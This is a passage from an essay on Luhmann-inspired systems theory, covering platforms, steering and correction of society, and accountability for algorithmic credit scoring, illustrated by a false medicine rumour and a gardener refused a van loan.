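| Account | What the platform is | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Nassehi | A machine for finding patterns in behaviour, which businesses, parties and researchers each use in their own way | The ranking mostly creates groups that did not exist before |
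| Stichweh | An organisation that takes part in the economy, law and the mass media at once | Courts and newsrooms give up their own criteria when they deal with it |
| Tække | An algorithm that includes and excludes people one by one | Managers routinely overrule the algorithm for reasons of their own |
| Räwel | A step towards society as an organisation, with accounts as membership | People whom the platform expels lose nothing outside it |
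| Baecker | A network in which publishers, advertisers, users and code shape one another's identities | Courts and newsrooms keep their own criteria whatever the ranking does |

Suppose users keep sharing a false report that the new medicine causes blindness, so the platform ranks it highly. Advertisers complain, the manufacturer threatens to sue, a patients' forum protests against censorship, and a moderator removes the post under the company's rules. This mix of money, law and opinion looks like Baecker's network, but it fits Stichweh's account equally well, because he expects an organisation to answer to several functional systems at once. Even if the company treats a court order as one more cost to weigh against advertising revenue, Luhmann's theory can explain this, since businesses have always counted fines as a cost.

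Evidence that could decide between Stichweh and Baecker has to come from outside the platform. An editor may print the rumour because the ranking rewards it, but if the editor later publishes an embarrassed correction, the old standard of accuracy still holds. If the judge in the manufacturer's case asks whether a statute makes the platform liable, and uses the number of shares only to estimate the damage, law is working as Luhmann described it. For the strong reading to hold, judges would have to settle such cases by what the platform, the advertisers and the forum would each tolerate, and lawyers would have to defend this as good judging.

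## Can a networked society be steered or held to account?

The judge, the editor and the platform company in the last example have no common superior. Luhmann saw this as a basic condition of modern society, so even before algorithms linked society's parts, systems theorists were arguing about how anyone could steer it, meaning deliberately change its course. Accountability is less demanding than steering because it requires only that people can attribute a decision to someone who must answer for it. A court may do this in a single case even if nobody can direct society as a whole.

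### Steering from outside

Environmental damage was one of Luhmann's examples. As Mölders recounts in *Korrektur und Gesellschaft* (2021), Luhmann thought that protest movements and the mass media could force politics, business and science to respond to the problem, but that each would do so only in its own terms. Politicians make speeches, companies raise prices, and scientists begin projects that uncover further gaps in knowledge.

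Luhmann did not expect people to stop trying to steer. In a passage Mölders quotes in *Wie ist Einflussnahme in einer multipel differenzierten Gesellschaft möglich?* (2021), Luhmann defines control as a system's observation of itself after attempts at steering. For instance, a government that taxes a pollutant can watch whether emissions fall and then change the tax. It adjusts its own conduct, as the nurse did with her pump, while companies decide for themselves whether to pay or emit less.

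The legal scholar Gunther Teubner and the sociologist Helmut Willke accepted this limit in 1984 and asked what law could still do. In their answer, which became known as context steering, legislators leave the result open and set up procedures that make organisations examine their own effects. According to Mölders, the aim was to get each system to check whether it leaves the others an environment they can use. For the new medicine, a legislature would require the manufacturer to hear doctors and patients before changing the dose, and to publish its reasons, but would not fix the dose itself.

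Teubner later came to think that worldwide public criticism and protest put more pressure on companies than state law does. He speaks of pressure to learn, meaning that a company changes its own rules, but only because outsiders force it to.

### Who corrects society?

Marc Mölders, a sociologist at Bielefeld, and Thilo Hagendorff use systems theory to explain how correction can succeed. Mölders studies investigative journalism, while Hagendorff, in a 2014 book, looks to protest movements and to systems of therapy, consulting and steering. In *Die menschliche Freiheit* ("Human freedom"), Baecker (2021) doubts that a society can hand such an important task to specialists.

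Baecker starts from Luhmann's two divisions of society, one between functional systems and the other between face-to-face interactions, organisations, protest movements and society itself. These systems constantly disturb each other. A hospital must take account of law and medical research, and medicine depends on people who turn up, act and decide. Correction is therefore already part of normal operations before any specialist arrives.

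Baecker concedes that much of the evidence favours his opponents. If correction is left to specialists, and everyone else notices only the criticism they have learned to notice, it is easy to see why society continues almost undisturbed on a path of ecological self-destruction.

But Baecker thinks specialisation also weakens criticism, because people can reject it more easily once they know where it comes from. A manufacturer can dismiss a report on side effects as typical journalism, but the same doubt is harder to dismiss when the company's own chemist raises it in a meeting.

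Baecker explains why such doubts keep arising by turning to Luhmann's theory, which places human beings outside society. Critics often attack this idea, but Baecker sees it as the basis of human freedom. Because the chemist is not a component of the company, she can agree, stay silent, resign or go to the press. Baecker borrows from the philosopher Giambattista Vico the idea that the human will is free but weak, and he doesn't picture a heroic individual taking on society. His point is that every communication has to allow for someone who might not go along with it. Even the rules people make for security show where someone could deviate.

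He concludes that every social system continually confronts itself with criticism and rejects most of it. Nothing guarantees that correction will succeed or that humanity will survive. He still draws the practical lesson that a society in such ecological danger should not restrict human freedom in ways that obstruct its self-criticism.

This explains why no organisation can make itself immune to doubt, but it doesn't explain when doubt will change anything. The theory is consistent both with a company withdrawing a dangerous drug and with a company ignoring its chemist. Baecker partly admits this problem. He treats even the suspicion that his concept of society describes an illusion as a further sign of people's ability to say no, and he remarks that this neatly immunises the theory against criticism.

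In his reply, Mölders agrees that society doesn't outsource its correction to journalists. But he objects that Baecker looks only at how systems process criticism and ignores the people who prompt it, and so misses half of what sociologists could learn. For example, Mölders reports that staff at the American newsroom ProPublica consider which readers respond to "fracking" and which to "hydraulic fracturing". They also find out what the people able to change something read, often a specialist publication with few subscribers, and try to appear there. The reporters behind the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, turned the files into searchable databases so that the matter would come up again. Local journalists then kept watch until legislators acted.

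These methods partly answer Baecker's point about the known sender. An official who reads a criticism in her own trade journal can't so easily dismiss it as coming from outsiders. But the methods cost money, and Mölders describes the result as one elite correcting others. His recent research is on wealthy philanthropic organisations such as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which can hire education researchers, approach school politicians and revise its programme for years. On his account, power belongs to those who can afford to insist. This is a serious gap in Baecker's essay, because although everyone may be free to say no, people have very unequal means to keep saying it.

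### Messages without a sender

Baecker remarks that a known sender makes a message easier to reject. If he is right, the anonymous messages that, in his account, computers put on people's screens should be harder to reject. A patient who disagrees with a doctor can suspect the doctor of vanity or haste, but she has nobody to suspect when a risk figure appears on a screen.

In the article on communication, Baecker asked for a culture that "describes and conventionalizes the reasons" for accepting or rejecting what people attribute to computers. He also wanted structures that let machines develop their own "intransparency". Without these, he expected another Luddism, a revolt against the machines, and he thought society should keep that option open.

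In the same article, Baecker doubted that computers were taking part in communication yet, although he had written in the 2007 foreword that they were beginning to. By 2019 he assumed that they were taking part. *KI, Digitalisierung und Gesellschaft* (2026), taz's review of the 2026 book, presents AIs as social actors. Baecker himself distinguishes the terms in his preface, writing that people live, machines compute, and communication communicates.

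Baecker now prefers the "Durkheim test" to Alan Turing's test of whether somebody could mistake a machine for a person. He takes it from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who named it after Émile Durkheim. A machine passes if it can fit cooperatively into social systems, including interactions with people. Luhmann had suspected that consciousness might be easier to build than this ability. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA seemed to have it, but Baecker notes that it managed this only by answering every statement with a question.

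The test is useful because it shifts attention from the machine to its setting. But it doesn't specify who judges the cooperation. A program may fit smoothly into a bank's work without helping the bank's customers. Passing the test also doesn't determine who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

Baecker also insists that nobody can compute society. Mölders cites two opponents of this claim, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, whose accelerationist manifesto revives the cybernetic planning of the last century. On this view, planning was sound but lacked suitable data. Digital companies now hold such data, and common ownership could put the data to public use. Baecker replies, in effect, that better data won't help. He describes data as chance events that somebody has stopped for a moment and that then form a new pattern with other data. He intends his own "calculus of the situation" to demonstrate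 that social life is incalculable, though he says it does not prove this.

### A refused loan

Suppose a self-employed gardener asks her bank for 8,000 euros to buy a van. The bank buys a score from an agency, which calculates it from her supermarket purchases, her phone contacts and data from a health app. She scores 580, and the bank refuses her because it requires 600. When she complains, the clerk points to the score. The agency replies that the bank makes the decisions, and the app company points to a box she once ticked. The agency's programmers never wrote a rule about people like her, because the model derived its weights from data on earlier borrowers.

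Each answer is partly true, but the people in this chain did make decisions.

| Party | What its people decided | What they could answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | To rely on the score and require 600 | Why 580 is not enough, and whether staff may overrule it |
| Agency | Which data to buy and which past borrowers to learn from | Whether contacts and health belong in a credit score |
| App company | To sell the health data | Whether the gardener agreed to this use |

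Baecker also observes that code has to meet only one condition, which is that it runs. A program will therefore not separate a prescription from a shopping bill unless people require it to. He uses the term "surveillance" for cases where ratings and profiles get back to the people they describe and change what they do. If the gardener hears that her brother's debts lower her score, she may ring him less often, and compensation for the refused loan would not repair that harm.

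His most practical contribution comes from the article on communication, which adopts Jurgen Ruesch and Gregory Bateson's criterion that the correction of errors is evidence of communication. Suppose the gardener collects medicine for her mother and the app records it as the gardener's own. She can tell the clerk, but if the correction never reaches the score, then by Baecker's standard the score is not taking part in communication with her, and somebody else has to do so on its behalf. An auditor could check this by entering a known error, reporting it as a customer would, and seeing whether anything changes.

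Other parts of the theory help her less. The bank can use her score even though nobody can compute society. Of 1,000 applicants with that score, perhaps 80 would default. The bank can't tell which, so it turns away all 1,000, including about 920 who would have repaid, and may still make a profit. Her freedom to refuse doesn't help much either, because she needs the bank to say yes. She could go elsewhere, but other banks may buy the same score. Her objection gains force only if a court, a regulator or a newsroom takes it up, and Baecker plays down the role of these specialists.

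### Does opacity excuse anyone?

If opacity is normal and control has to replace understanding, the companies that build and sell scores have the convenient defence that nobody understands such systems and customers must learn to live with them.

The sociologist Richard Münch raises a related objection in a conversation with Heiko Kleve in the journal *Soziologie* (2025). He criticises Nassehi's writings and those of Jürgen Kaube and André Kieserling on political polarisation, but doesn't discuss Baecker or algorithms. Münch warns that theorists who say complexity overwhelms people turn specific, solvable grievances into a vague unease. He says the only remedy left is then to lecture those who complain, which suits the ruling elites. The gardener, who wants to know why the agency has her health data, has a specific grievance of this kind.

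Baecker recognises such interests. In his editorial for the same issue of *Soziologie*, he suspects that attacks on the rule of law and orderly administration benefit data models that do not assume order, and that the real aim is to abolish data protection. He admits he is exaggerating. Still, he ends by invoking the duty to observe dark times and does not propose any defence of the protections he sees under attack.

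Other theorists who work with Luhmann's ideas go further. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Teubner and Anna Beckers accept that programs make decisions nobody can fully predict, and match liability to how people use the programs. A company that delegates a decision to a program would answer for the program's wrongful decisions much as an employer answers for an employee's. If people and programs work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the members of the joint enterprise would share liability. If many interconnected programs cause damage and nobody can find a culprit, the industry would pay through a fund.

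In the gardener's case, the rule on delegation would stop the bank from blaming the machine. She would still have to show that the refusal was wrongful, and it may not be if it was statistically sound. Liability therefore depends on a legal standard for what a lender may take into account.

Elena Esposito, who studied with Luhmann, argues in *Artificial Communication* (2022) that algorithms can serve as partners in communication without understanding anything. In her work on explanation, she adds that people have always explained their decisions without revealing what went on in their brains. A company can likewise give reasons that a customer can question, even if nobody can follow every step of its model. But the company may give a plausible story that has little connection to the model's calculation, so somebody independent has to compare the two.

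Similarly, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, which prevents the agency and the lender from each disclaiming responsibility for the decision. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how a company used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

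Baecker asks for conventional reasons to accept or reject a computer's output, but does not say what those reasons should be. Nor does he propose rules for liability or regulation. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit contains one such reason, since it bars lenders from using health data to judge whether a borrower can repay. This keeps medical information out of a business decision, although a computer could easily combine the two.
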